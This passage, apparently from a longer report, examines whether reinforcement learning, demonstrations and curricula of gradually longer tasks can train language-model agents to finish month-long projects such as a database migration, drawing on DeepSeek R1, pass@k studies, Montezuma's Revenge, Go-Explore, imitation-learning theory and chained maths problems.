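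The base model mattered a great deal. In early trials with 7-billion- and 16-billion-parameter models, reinforcement learning repeatedly failed to improve AIME scores, and the models began to repeat themselves as their answers got longer. Models of 32 billion parameters and more did improve, so DeepSeek concludes that the method needs a large enough model. But reinforcement learning also worked on Qwen2-Math-7B, which was no larger than the smallest model that failed. This suggests that pretraining content matters as well as size, although the training runs may have differed in other ways.

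People also wrote most of the problems. For the R1 models, DeepSeek collected 26,000 maths questions from exams and competitions, 17,000 programming-contest problems, 8,000 bug fixes from public software projects, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems, some of them machine-generated. Almost every problem came with an answer or a set of tests. When the contest websites kept their tests private, DeepSeek used an older model to write new ones and checked them against correct and incorrect solutions that contestants had submitted.

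This is human data, but none of it records how a person solved a problem. It is also relatively cheap, because schools, competitions and programmers had already produced it for other purposes. Nobody has a comparable collection of four-week projects with a way to check each one.

DeepSeek also limited reinforcement learning on problems that were difficult or slow to check. It excluded mathematical proofs because a program could not easily judge them, and it did little training on software engineering because each evaluation took so long. R1 solved 49.2% of the real software bugs in SWE-bench Verified, against 42.0% for DeepSeek-V3, the company's earlier chat model built on the same base model. The gap was much larger on the AIME, where R1 scored 79.8% and V3 scored 39.2%.

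### Does practice add ability or bring it out?

Guo and colleagues conclude that pretrained models have substantial potential for complex reasoning, and that hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computing power can bring it out. Other researchers have asked whether reinforcement learning does more than that. If it only makes a model's existing successes more frequent, pretraining or demonstrations must supply every ability a month-long project requires. If it can build new abilities, the model could learn some of what the project requires through practice.

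Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many tries at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ tries. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each try, its chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 2% of the time. After reinforcement learning, it solves one of them 60% of the time and the other never. Its average pass@1, the chance of solving a problem in one try, rises from 2% to 30%. But given 256 tries, the base model has a 99.4% chance of solving each problem at least once, while the trained model still solves only one of them, so average pass@256 falls from 99.4% to 50%.

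Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. They compared models of 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning. The starting models were base models, except in programming and images, where they had already had some supervised training. The trained models did better with one try or a few, but with tens or hundreds of tries, the starting models overtook them on every benchmark. On one set of science and maths questions, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version with 128 tries. The base model could also solve nearly all of the AIME problems that the trained model could.

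A model with hundreds of tries may guess the right number, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable problems in GSM8K, a set of school maths questions. The base model had reached the right answer to 25 of them, and for 24 of these at least one answer had sound reasoning. Guessing is also unlikely to explain the programming results, because a program has to pass every test. The researchers then tested whether the trained models did worse only because their answers were less varied. Making the trained model's output as random as the base model's helped slightly, but the base model stayed ahead.

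By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1's output beat its base model however many tries the two were given. Yue and colleagues conclude that demonstrations from a stronger model can add reasoning patterns that reinforcement learning, as currently practised, does not.

Their training runs were much smaller than DeepSeek's, with 2,000 problems and 8 answers per problem. Using 32 answers per problem improved pass@k a little, but the base model still scored higher. They leave open whether much more training would change the result, and suggest that agents interacting with an environment over many steps might learn more than models that write one answer.

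The same pattern has turned up in newer models. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-14B's pass@1 by 2.1 percentage points, while its pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3%. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) gives a mathematical account of why this might happen. It treats a model as a mixture of solution strategies applied across many problems, and training as a change in how often the model uses each strategy. Once the strategies have specialised, any update that raises pass@1 must lower the chance of success on some problem. However, the proof assumes that training can't give a model new strategies, which is the point in dispute.

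### The case that practice adds something

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "ability". *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) proposes a strict definition for agents, under which reinforcement learning expands an agent's capability only if the trained agent can solve a problem that the base agent could not solve in any number of tries, given the same limit on steps per try. Solving problems more reliably counts only as a gain in efficiency.

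A language model normally gives every possible token at least a tiny probability, so with unlimited tries it could eventually produce any solution, just as random typing could. Yue and colleagues make the same point, which is why they stop at about a thousand tries. Whether an ability is "new" therefore depends on how many tries count as reasonable. A thousand tries are practical for a maths problem, but hardly anyone could run a thousand attempts at a four-week migration. For a company that needs the migration, an agent that went from succeeding once in a thousand attempts to succeeding in half of them would have gained a new ability.

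Practice might also combine small skills into larger ones. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning makes a model better at sub-tasks it can already solve, which lets it build chains of reasoning that the base model lacked. Suppose a problem has ten steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. It gets all ten right about once in 1,000 tries, so it has only a 22% chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 tries. If training on easier problems raises its success rate to 95% per step, without teaching it any new kind of step, it solves the whole problem 60% of the time. With twenty steps, the base model succeeds about once in a million tries and the trained model 36% of the time.

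This argument depends on sub-tasks that the model can practise separately. The migration has some, such as rewriting a report, but the change of plan on day 8 isn't one. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims that training with a curriculum can extend a model's reasoning beyond that of its base model.

The evidence from agents is encouraging but inconclusive. *KARL* (2026) compares GLM 4.5 Air with versions trained by reinforcement learning as "knowledge agents". After three rounds of training, a single attempt by the agent was as good as the original model's best of eight, and the better of two attempts beat the original's best of sixteen. *KARL* presents this as learning beyond what the base model knew. But in experiments by Yue and colleagues, base models often needed tens or hundreds of tries to catch up with the trained ones, so sixteen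 may be too few to tell.

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) compares Qwen3-4B-Base with a version trained by the same algorithm as R1-Zero. Across 16 answers to an AIME problem, the trained model used about 3 different openings, while the base model used nearly 16. The trained model wrote "wait" about 5.7 times per answer and the base model 0.3 times. The researchers then let the base model write the answers but replaced a small number of its tokens with the trained model's choices. With 256 tries, this combination solved more problems than the trained model, and its answers were more varied. Making the base model favour the answers it already found probable did not reliably produce the same gain on the AIME.

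These results suggest that reinforcement learning adds something mainly in a few choices, and that the loss of variety is a side effect developers could perhaps avoid. The engineer's month may be similar. Most of her actions were routine for someone who knows databases, and a few decisions mattered most. If so, an agent that knows databases well might need to learn only those few decisions.

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes the current consensus as a middle position in which reinforcement learning mostly sharpens what a model can already do, but may produce new behaviour on tasks at the edge of its ability. It also cites a formal result that no algorithm of this kind can make progress if the base model never produces a correct answer. Both sides can accept that result, and it is the one that matters most for long projects.

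### From exam questions to projects

R1-Zero could learn from practice because its base model already solved 15.6% of AIME problems. If all the problems had been equally hard, 16 tries would have included at least one success 93% of the time. Pretraining made this possible because a worked solution to a maths problem fits on a page, and the web has many such pages. For a four-week migration, the web has finished products, advice such as "always rehearse going back", and reports that engineers write after something fails, but very few accounts that follow a project from start to finish. The pretraining data may therefore contain all the advice a model needs for the migration but no example of someone deciding, with three weeks left, which advice applied. Developers could test whether pretraining is enough by giving a pretrained model several hundred attempts at such projects, with no demonstrations,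 and counting the successes. R1-Zero's method needs some successes to learn from, so if there are none, the developers would first have to raise the pass rate some other way.

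## Why is a success at a long task hard to reach by trial and error, and what does a demonstration change?

An agent learns nothing from an outcome reward until at least one attempt succeeds, and the chance of success shrinks quickly as a task gets longer. Researchers call this the exploration problem.

Suppose the migration turns on one important decision per working day, or 20 in four weeks, and a pretrained agent gets each one right with probability 0.8. Suppose also that a single wrong decision ruins the project. The agent then succeeds with probability

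$$0.8^{20} \approx 0.0115,$$

or about once in 87 attempts. A project five times as long has 100 such decisions, and the same agent finishes it about once in 5 billion attempts. With 5,000 machines that each complete one attempt a day, the first success would take about 2,700 years on average. But an agent that gets each decision right with probability 0.99 finishes the 100-decision project 37% of the time.

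This calculation leaves out recovery from mistakes. The engineer made several mistakes but finished because she caught each one. Suppose the agent notices half of its wrong decisions and retries each of those once, with the same odds of success. Each decision is then right with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.88, and the agent finishes the 20-decision project about once in 13 attempts and the 100-decision project about once in 356,000. If it notices 90% of its wrong decisions, it finishes the shorter project 32% of the time and the longer one about once in 318 attempts. So learning to check results that look right can help as much as learning to make fewer mistakes.

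The calculation also treats errors as independent. An agent may misunderstand the whole project in some attempts and do well in the others, so that its errors cluster in the bad attempts and it succeeds more often than the formula predicts. But an agent may also get one particular decision wrong every time. If it never doubts a clean result on day 12, it never succeeds, even if it gets each of the other 19 decisions right 84% of the time and so averages about 80% across all 20.

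### Successes and failures in one group

The training method behind R1-Zero compares attempts at the same task, so a group of attempts teaches something only if it contains both a success and a failure. Call the pass rate $p$ and the number of attempts $n$. All $n$ succeed with probability $p^n$, and all $n$ fail with probability $(1-p)^n$. The chance of a mixed group is what remains:

$$1 - p^n - (1-p)^n.$$

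*Explore More, Drift Less* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to explain why agents often fail to learn hard tasks. At a pass rate of 5%, a group of 8 attempts is mixed 34% of the time, and a group of 32 is mixed 81% of the time. For the migration, which has a pass rate of 1 in 87, the figures are 9% and 31%, and a group needs about 139 attempts to have an 80% chance of being mixed. For the same chance, the 100-decision project would need groups of about 8 billion attempts.

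*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* points out that when the pass rate $p$ is small, the chance that a group of $n$ attempts is mixed, with both passes and failures, is roughly $n$ times $p$. Doubling a tiny pass rate therefore roughly doubles the number of useful groups. *PATS* (2026) shows that this chance peaks at a pass rate of one half, where 99% of groups of eight are mixed. The chance is as low at a pass rate of 95% as at 5%, so an agent that has almost mastered a task also learns little from repeating it.

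The formula needs each task's pass rate, and an average over tasks can mislead. If an agent always succeeds at one migration in 20 and never at the other 19, its average pass rate is 5%, but no group contains both successes and failures. Pu and colleagues suggest measuring the pass rate of the hardest tasks in a small pilot and treating the resulting group size as a minimum.

Pu and colleagues also warn about groups of attempts with a single success, because R1-Zero's scoring gives a rare success so much weight that one lucky attempt sets the direction of the whole update. They therefore recommend larger groups. They trained a 14-billion-parameter agent with outcome rewards alone, and it topped the public leaderboard of AppWorld, a test of everyday tasks in apps.

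Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, measured how many useful groups a whole training run needs. They trained small language models from scratch on nine million text puzzles. In a typical puzzle, a key opens a chest four times out of five, but sometimes the lock has changed and only a hammer works. If the key fails twice, a good player switches to the hammer. They varied how often the puzzles showed this switch, then trained the models further using reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward.

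The researchers tested the models on nine such rules, and most runs learned to switch on all of them or on none. Before training, the researchers calculated how many groups would contain at least one attempt that switched and won. One in ten runs learned when the expected number was 10, half when it was about 35, and nine in ten when it was 80. When switching was too rare, practice made it rarer still, because the key usually worked and kept earning rewards. At one such level, no run learned with the normal amount of practice, but 15 of 20 learned with four or eight times as much.

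Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues got better results with smaller groups. With the same total number of attempts, 9 of 10 runs learned with groups of 4 or 16, but only 1 of 10 learned with groups of 256. Both this result and the advice to use larger groups follow from the formula. At a pass rate of 5%, developers can split 1,024 attempts into 128 groups of 8, of which about 43 will be mixed, or 32 groups of 32, of which about 26 will be mixed. A larger group is more likely to be mixed, but splitting the same attempts into smaller groups produces more mixed groups overall. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues also used a scoring rule that gives less weight to a lone success, so their small groups avoided the problem that worries Pu and colleagues.

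If 35 useful groups were enough for the migration, the agent would need about 3,200 attempts in groups of eight, which the 5,000 machines could run in a day. The 100-decision project would need about 170 billion attempts. These are rough estimates because the threshold of 35 comes from puzzles and from models with at most 85 million parameters, but the gap is too large for a different threshold to close.

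Developers can also try to train an agent on groups of attempts that all failed. Yang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from All-Failed Groups via First-Visit Coverage in Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, rank the attempts in such a group by how often a step led to something the agent had not yet seen in that attempt. Agents trained this way did better at household tasks of 20 to 50 steps in a text-based simulator. But when the researchers resumed failed attempts from where they had stopped, those with more new observations were not clearly closer to success.

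### Starting from the middle of a recording

To reach the first key in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to get down a ladder, a rope and another ladder, jump over a skull and climb a third ladder. The chances of getting each move right multiply, as they do in the migration. Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, report that random play earns a reward only about once in half a million steps. A demonstration can shorten the search by giving the agent better places to start.

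Salimans and Chen recorded one game of about 15 minutes, using a tool that let them rewind and correct their mistakes. They then trained an agent as follows:

1. The agent starts near the end of the recorded game and plays on from there. In the first room, for example, it would start right in front of the key, one jump away.
2. It learns from the game's score by ordinary reinforcement learning.
3. Once at least 20% of attempts match or beat the recorded score for the rest of the game, the program moves the starting point a little earlier.
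4. This continues until the agent starts at the beginning.

The agent always has a short unfamiliar stretch ahead of it, followed by a part of the game it can already play.

Salimans and Chen use a walk of $N$ steps along a cliff to explain why a demonstration reduces the practice needed. At each step, one of two actions is right and the other ends the attempt, and the only reward is at the far end. An agent that starts at the beginning and acts at random needs about $2^N$ steps to reach the reward. An agent that starts from recorded positions first learns the last step, then the one before it, and so on. It needs about $N$ steps of practice for each of the $N$ positions, or $N^2$ in total. For 20 steps, this is 400 instead of about a million, and for 100 steps, 10,000 instead of about $10^{30}$. When they ran this toy problem, the practice needed grew as they had predicted.

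In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent scored 74,500 points, compared with 71,500 in the recording and 41,098 for the previous best published result. It collected more diamonds than the recorded player and used a key that reappears after a while, which Salimans and Chen had not known about. It could find these improvements because they rewarded it for its score and never for copying the recorded moves. Training took 50 billion frames, or about 26 years of play.

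The method requires a game that can be reset to any recorded state, and the skill it produced was fragile. When Salimans and Chen made the game randomly repeat a quarter of the agent's actions, the average score fell to about 10,000. They also failed to find settings that worked for the full length of two other Atari games, Gravitar and Pitfall.

Developers could train an agent on the migration in this way if they saved both databases and all the code at the end of each of the engineer's 20 days. The agent would first practice the last day, then the last two, and so on. Since it would already have learned the later days, its pass rate at each new stage would start near 0.8, and 83% of groups of eight would contain both passes and failures. The table assumes that each stage needs 35 useful groups, the same number as learning the whole project from the beginning. It counts a run through half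 the project as half an attempt.

| Decisions in the project | Chance of success from the beginning | Attempts needed from the beginning | Full-length attempts needed with recorded starting points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 in 87 | 3,200 | 3,500 |
| 30 | 1 in 808 | 28,000 | 5,200 |
| 100 | 1 in 4.9 billion | 170 billion | 17,000 |

By this rough estimate, the recording does not reduce the practice needed for a 20-decision project, because the agent succeeds often enough without it. At 30 decisions it cuts the practice to about a fifth, and at 100 it reduces the practice from an impossible amount to a feasible one. The project length at which a recording starts to help depends on the success rate per decision. At a rate of 0.9, for example, the agent would finish the 20-decision project once in eight attempts, and a recording would help little.

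For this purpose, developers need the intermediate states of the engineer's work more than her actions or reasons. Regular backups would provide most of what they need. The agent would also need notes on what happened before its starting point, such as why the converted code failed.

### Finding the starting points without a person

A program can also find useful starting points by itself. *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) does this in two phases. In the first, it keeps an archive of the situations it has reached and the actions that led to each one. It picks one of these situations, restores the game to that point, plays on at random and archives any new situations. In the second phase, it trains an agent on the best action sequences it has found instead of human demonstrations.

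Ecoffet and colleagues blame the failures of earlier algorithms partly on the way they return to distant places. An agent that has reached a far room has to repeat a long and precise series of moves to get back, but the random moves it makes to explore usually knock it off course. Go-Explore returns to the room first and only then makes random moves.

The program has to decide which situations count as new. In Montezuma's Revenge, it shrank each screen image to 11 by 8 pixels and treated identical small images as the same situation. With no other knowledge of the game, the agent averaged 43,763 points. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) reports almost the same score for a refined version, in a test that randomly repeated some of the agent's actions. The agent that Salimans and Chen trained on a human recording had dropped to about 10,000 under similar conditions.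 The refined version used Salimans and Chen's backward training, but with ten recordings from its own exploration and with random disturbances during practice.

Human knowledge still helped. When Ecoffet and colleagues described each situation by its room, position, level and keys, the average score rose to 1,731,645, above the human record of 1.2 million. In a simulated task, a robot arm earned a reward only for putting an object on the right shelf. A standard algorithm never earned a reward in a billion frames of training. Go-Explore, again using a description that people had chosen, learned to succeed in 99% of trials.

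In one version of the algorithm, the agent learned to return to archived situations itself instead of having the game restored. With the human-designed description, it averaged 97,728 points, far below the version that restored the game but well above the 43,791 points of the version without that description.

For a migration, restoring a test machine is easy, and a pretrained agent can try sensible commands, whereas Go-Explore pressed buttons at random. Deciding which situations are new and worth keeping is harder. A changed row in a database may be trivial, or it may make every invoice a cent short. Developers could record which hidden checks pass, but they would have to write the checks first. A human recording avoids this problem because the engineer has already chosen which situations to pass through.

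### What a demonstration is worth in theory

A recording can save an agent a lot of practice even if it shows only what the demonstrator saw, not what she did. *Provably Efficient Imitation Learning from Observation Alone* (Sun, Vemula and colleagues, 2019) constructs tasks of $H$ steps and proves that any reinforcement-learning algorithm needs on the order of $2^H$ attempts to find a nearly optimal solution reliably. With a single recording of an expert's observations, an agent can find the expert's solution to these tasks for certain in about $H$ attempts.

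A path with 20 two-way forks has about a million endings. If only one of them has a reward, an agent without a recording has to try the endings one by one. With a recording of an expert reaching the reward, the agent can take one branch at each fork and compare what it sees with what the expert saw. If the two differ, the other branch is the right one, so the agent needs at most 20 tests.

Sun and colleagues designed these tasks for the proof. In such a maze, reaching a wrong ending gives the agent no information about where the right one is, whereas a failed migration produces error messages. A pretrained agent also has good reasons to prefer some branches. The theorem shows that a demonstration can save an exponential amount of practice, but the saving on a real project depends on how much the agent can learn from its failures.

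Other theoretical results give a smaller advantage. Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally*, compare the best possible worst-case rates for the two ways of learning, when the agent can meet only a limited number of situations. Leaving out constants, the number of attempts needed for reinforcement learning divided by the number of demonstrations needed for imitation is

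$$\frac{|A|\,H}{\varepsilon},$$

where $|A|$ is the number of possible actions at each step, $H$ is the number of steps and $\varepsilon$ is how far the agent may fall short of its target. With 10 possible actions, 100 steps worth up to one point each and a permitted shortfall of 10 points, reinforcement learning needs about 100 times as many attempts. Rajaraman and colleagues conclude that a good teacher is much better than step-by-step rewards. But a person needs a month to demonstrate a month-long project, while an attempt costs only computing. At 100 attempts to one demonstration, practice may well be cheaper. The comparison also gives the reinforcement learner a reward at every step, which an agent with only a final verdict doesn't have.

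### How well copying holds up over a long task

The usual way to learn from recordings is behaviour cloning, which trains an agent to copy what people did. The clone can fail most of its attempts and still solve the exploration problem. If copying other engineers' work raises the agent's success rate per decision from 0.8 to 0.9, it finishes the 20-decision migration once in 8 attempts instead of once in 87. About 65% of groups of eight attempts then contain both successes and failures, and reinforcement learning can improve the agent from there. On a 100-decision project, the same improvement gives one success in 38,000 attempts, and the clone would need a rate of 0.95 per decision to succeed once in 169.

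The classical worry is that errors compound. A clone learns only from the situations its demonstrator reached, so one wrong action may put it in a situation that no recording covers, where it is likely to make another mistake. Theorists showed in 2010 that if a clone goes wrong with probability $\varepsilon$ at each of $H$ steps, its total loss can grow with $\varepsilon H^2$. For example, suppose a task has 100 steps worth one point each, and a clone goes wrong 1% of the time. It loses one point on average if it recovers at once from each mistake, and 37 if it never recovers. Over 20 steps, a clone that never recovers would lose about two points on average.

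Rajaraman and colleagues compare this to driving. A driver whose car leaves the road can plan the way back only if she knows how the car responds. They show that an agent that fully knows how its environment responds can reduce the growth from $H^2$ to $H^{1.5}$. Over 100 steps, that is a tenfold reduction, ignoring constants. An agent can gain some of this knowledge by practising on a copy of the databases.

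Another remedy is to ask the demonstrator what she would do in the situations the clone reaches. The best-known version, DAgger, reduces the growth to linear growth in $H$ in tasks where a single wrong action is easy to repair. For the migration, an engineer would have to review the agent's project and suggest a better action at every step. Her review would cover mistakes that she would never have made herself, which recordings of her own work leave out.

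A stronger model can also play the part of the engineer. Qiao, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Imitation to Reward Discovery*, let a student model attempt tasks while a teacher model showed what it would have done at each point. They prove that the student's pass rate is at least

$$p_T - \sqrt{L/2},$$

where $p_T$ is the teacher's pass rate and $L$ measures how much the student's choices differ from the teacher's, added up over the whole task. If the teacher succeeds half the time and $L$ is 0.08, the student succeeds at least 30% of the time and needs at most 3.3 attempts on average for its first success. But $L$ accumulates. Over the engineer's 9,600 actions, the student could differ from the teacher by only about 0.000008 per action. The guarantee also needs a teacher that can already do the task, and no model can yet be relied on to finish four-week projects.

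Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, find that ordinary behaviour cloning can avoid the compounding altogether. They study the same formula that developers use to train language models. With $n$ recordings, they prove that the clone's expected shortfall is, with probability $1-\delta$, at most

$$8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

Here $R$ is the largest possible total reward, which is 1 for a project with a pass-or-fail verdict, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of ways of behaving that the model can learn. The length of the task does not appear in the formula because a longer recording also contains more examples. If the model uses the same parameters at every step, as language models do, the extra examples reduce the error per step enough to offset the extra steps. The older analysis left out this effect because it took the error per step as given and multiplied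 it by the number of steps.

The result requires that the model can reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour, that the total reward does not grow with the length of the task, and that the demonstrator always acts the same way in the same situation. If her actions vary, the shortfall can shrink much more slowly, so that halving it may take four times as many recordings instead of twice as many. Foster and colleagues tested the prediction by training clones of a simulated walking robot and an Atari player on tasks of different lengths. The clones did no worse on the longer tasks. Both demonstrators were programs, however, and neither task is much like a project in which early choices limit later ones.

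The engineer probably doesn't meet these conditions. She might move the switch date because of a phone call that the recording software missed, and no model could predict the move from the recording. Another engineer might make a different choice with the same information. More importantly, under this result, long tasks need no more recordings than short ones, but they may still need many. For a model with only a thousand possible ways of behaving, the formula requires about 850 recordings to limit the shortfall to 0.1 with 95% confidence. For a four-week project, that is about 70 years of one person's work. A language model can behave in far more than a thousand ways, although it starts with much relevant knowledge that the formula doesn't account for. With one recording, the formula gives no guarantee.

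### One recording of one migration

A single recording is therefore more useful as a set of starting points than as an example to copy. It proves that the project can be finished, and it lets the agent start past stretches that it is too unlikely to get through by chance. It doesn't show what to do after mistakes the engineer didn't make, or which of her 9,600 actions mattered. However, an agent that practises from her starting points may discover that it can skip the two days of patching.

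Developers also can't restore every state in the recording, because they can't make the finance department forget that its report broke. Each recording covers only one project, but developers who train an agent on several hundred migrations may not need a recording of each. In the puzzles, models that learned to switch tools usually did so on all nine rules at once, even where they had hardly ever tried the right tool. An agent that learns from one recorded migration to doubt a clean result may therefore occasionally succeed at others. Developers can save states from those successes as new starting points, much as Go-Explore does. They would then need people to record only the projects at which the agent still never succeeds.

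## Can training on shorter tasks lead up to month-long ones?

An agent that never finishes month-long projects may sometimes finish week-long ones and often finish day-long ones. Developers could therefore train it on day-long tasks first and lengthen them as it improves. If training at each length leaves the agent able to finish at least some tasks of the next length, it could eventually learn to finish month-long projects without anyone recording a human doing one.

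### The exchange under "A Bear Case"

In March 2025 this idea came up on LessWrong, a web forum where many people who work on AI safety argue about forecasts. *A Bear Case* (Ruthenis, 2025) had predicted that no known way of improving language models would lead to AI with general, human-level abilities. Ruthenis thinks a language model holds a large stock of memorised templates and loses track of a task once it becomes complicated in terms of those templates. He expected models trained with reinforcement learning to become reliable at some fixed tasks but to fail outside them.

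In another discussion, Ruthenis said that a task's length in hours is only a stand-in for what makes it hard, which is keeping a stable picture of a project while it grows from a textbook case into "some sprawling, highly specific, real-life mess." On day 1 the engineer has an ordinary database migration, but by day 16 she is also dealing with a rounding fault, a script that used to skip a table, a twelfth program she had missed and a finance department that needs its report.

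Optimists in the comments replied that training on long tasks would teach skills that nobody knows how to score directly. An AI that practises proving simple lemmas, the small results mathematicians use to build a proof, won't learn which lemmas are worth proving. If it practised on theorems that take months, it would have to learn this. Ruthenis called the argument plausible but saw a catch-22. An agent that is bad at choosing sub-problems will almost never succeed, so the developers might have to sample a million attempts of a million tokens each to get one success. That would be a trillion tokens, about a fifteenth of the text DeepSeek used to pretrain R1's base model.

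One answer was that successes are less rare than they look. Even a language model with 70 million parameters, tiny by current standards, does surprisingly well on a set of maths problems given 10,000 tries at each. Another was that developers would work up to the hard theorems from easier problems. One optimist guessed that they would double both the number of training problems and their average length every six months. If the average had been one hour in March 2025, it would reach 160 hours, a working month, in late 2028.

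Ruthenis predicted that training on gradually longer tasks would somehow stop working past a certain point. He thought the model would need a different way of representing a complicated problem, and none of its sampled attempts would contain one. He also thought a curriculum of gradually longer tasks wouldn't help, because reinforcement learning brings out abilities a model already has rather than rebuilding the model. He expected each small increase in the length of tasks a model can do to take steeply, perhaps exponentially, more computing.

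He did not say at what task length the method would stall, so his prediction is hard to refute. Steady growth in time horizons doesn't refute it, because developers may have used several times as much computing for each doubling as for the one before. The two sides disagree most clearly about how much computing the next doubling will take.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who leads the AI Futures Project, expects the doublings to come faster. Kokotajlo, in *All of Daniel Kokotajlo's Comments + Replies*, a page that collects his forum posts, at first argued from a definition. A system that can do whatever people can do, however long it takes them, has an infinite horizon, and a horizon that doubles at a fixed pace never becomes infinite. After some discussion he put less weight on this and more on an intuition, that getting from one hour to ten is harder than getting from one year to ten. In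 2025 he guessed that each doubling might take 10% less time than the one before. If the first took seven months, all the later ones together would fit into

$$7 + 7(0.9) + 7(0.9)^2 + \dots = \frac{7}{1-0.9} = 70 \text{ months}.$$

Going from two hours to a working month would take 34 months, against 44 at a constant pace.

The intuition is partly right, since a longer schedule can make a job easier. The engineer's plan to run both databases side by side for a week takes longer than switching in one night, but it gives her time to find and repair a fault. The extra time only helps an agent that looks for faults.

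### Chaining school problems

In October 2025 a group at Oxford, Princeton and Microsoft tested a small version of the curriculum. Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025), in *H1*, built long problems out of short ones, so that they needed no new data from people. They took questions from GSM8K, the set of school maths problems, and had a program feed each answer into the next question. One of their chains goes roughly like this:

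1. Weng babysits for 50 minutes at $12 an hour. What does she earn? ($10)
2. Betty wants a wallet that costs ten times the first answer. She has half the money, her parents add $15, and her grandparents add twice that. How much is missing? ($5)
3. James writes letters to two friends twice a week, and each letter has as many pages as the second answer. How many pages does he write in a year? (1,040)

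Motwani and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-3B Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter model, on single questions, then on chains of two, and so on up to five, with 200 updates per stage. The model gets all the questions in a chain at once, and the verifier checks only the last number. Three other copies got the same amount of computing but no curriculum. The table shows the percentage of chains that each copy solved. None of the copies had trained on chains of eight.

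| Training | 1 question | 2 questions | 3 questions | 5 questions | 8 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 82.8 | 35.1 | 20.1 | 3.6 | 0.0 |
| Single questions only | 86.8 | 37.1 | 21.4 | 3.9 | 0.0 |
| Chains of five only | 82.7 | 43.4 | 20.4 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| All lengths, in random order | 82.8 | 12.7 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Curriculum from one to five | 86.0 | 58.5 | 36.4 | 9.8 | 2.2 |

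Training on short questions made the model better at short questions but hardly any better at chains of questions. At least for this model, that counts against the idea that reinforcement learning on short tasks improves performance on long ones. Training on the random mix did worse than no training. A shortage of successes can't easily explain that, since the model could already solve a third of the two-question chains. That run may have gone wrong in some other way.

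The starting model also failed at chains far more often than its errors on single questions would predict. If it got each question right 82.8% of the time whatever came before, it would solve 39% of the chains of five, and it solved 3.6%. Motwani and colleagues conclude that a chain requires something more than its links, such as keeping track of earlier results. They write the chance that everything is still right after question $j$ as

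$$s_j = p\,\sigma_j\,s_{j-1},$$

where $p$ is the model's reliability on a single question and $\sigma_j$ is how well it copes with being at position $j$ in a chain. From their figures, $\sigma_2$ was about 0.51 before training and 0.79 after the curriculum. Some of the shortfall may have a duller cause, since chaining puts odd numbers into questions that were written for other ones.

A large gap remained after the whole curriculum. The model got 86.0% of single questions right, which would give 47% on chains of five if single-question accuracy were all that mattered, but it solved 9.8% of them.

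Each stage prepared the model for the next, as the optimists expected. Training on chains of up to three raised its pass rate on chains of four from 6.7% to 15.6%. If all the chains were equally hard, the share of eight-attempt groups with both passes and failures would rise from 43% to 74%, so the next stage would start with many more groups the model could learn from.

The experiment also bears on whether reinforcement learning can add abilities. Yue and colleagues had found that base models catch up with their trained versions when both get enough tries. Motwani and colleagues gave their models up to 128 tries at chains of six, seven and eight questions. The copy trained only on single questions soon reached the limits of the starting model, but the copy trained with the curriculum stayed well ahead of it. They take this as evidence that the curriculum taught something new. The starting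 model's pass rate was near zero at those lengths, so more than 128 tries might close some of the gap.

### How far the gains carried

Motwani and colleagues then tested the model on problems that were not chained together. Its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 5.1% to 10.5%, or from about 1.5 to 3.2 of the 30 questions, compared with 6.9% after ordinary training on single questions. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, its score rose from 64.2% to 69.2%, compared with 66.2% after ordinary training. Its accuracy on logic puzzles rose from 22.9% to 47.1%, while ordinary training lowered it to 12.4%. Its scores on reading very long documents and on following chains of arbitrary codes each rose by about three percentage points.

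In other subjects it improved little or got worse. Its score fell from 3.7% to 2.6% in geometry and from 76.2% to 74.9% on a simulation puzzle called the Game of Life, and rose only from 2.7% to 4.2% on a matrix task. Its AIME score fell from 7.2% after chains of two to 5.7% after chains of three, then rose again. Two other small models also improved, one of them on chains of harder maths problems.

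The results are good for a model of this size, but a chain of five school questions is still one written answer, which might take a person ten minutes. A 160-hour project is about a thousand times longer. The experiment also leaves out a part of long work that Ruthenis cares about. A chain lists its questions in order, so the model has to remember and reuse results but never has to decide what to work on next, as the engineer did on day 8 when she dropped the converted code and changed the plan.

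Another result may be more useful to a developer with few long projects. Motwani and colleagues compared several curricula with the same total number of problems but different shares of short and long ones. Models trained on a mix with moderately more short problems did as well on long ones as models trained on equal shares, provided that each stage of training continued until the model stopped improving, which took more computing. They found a similar trade-off between long problems and computing when they trained models to multiply. More training can therefore make up for a shortage of long tasks to some extent, but both experiments still included some.

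### What the proof of an exponential saving assumes

Motwani and colleagues also prove, in a simplified model, that a curriculum reduces the practice needed from an amount that grows exponentially with the length of the task to one that grows polynomially. The argument runs as follows:

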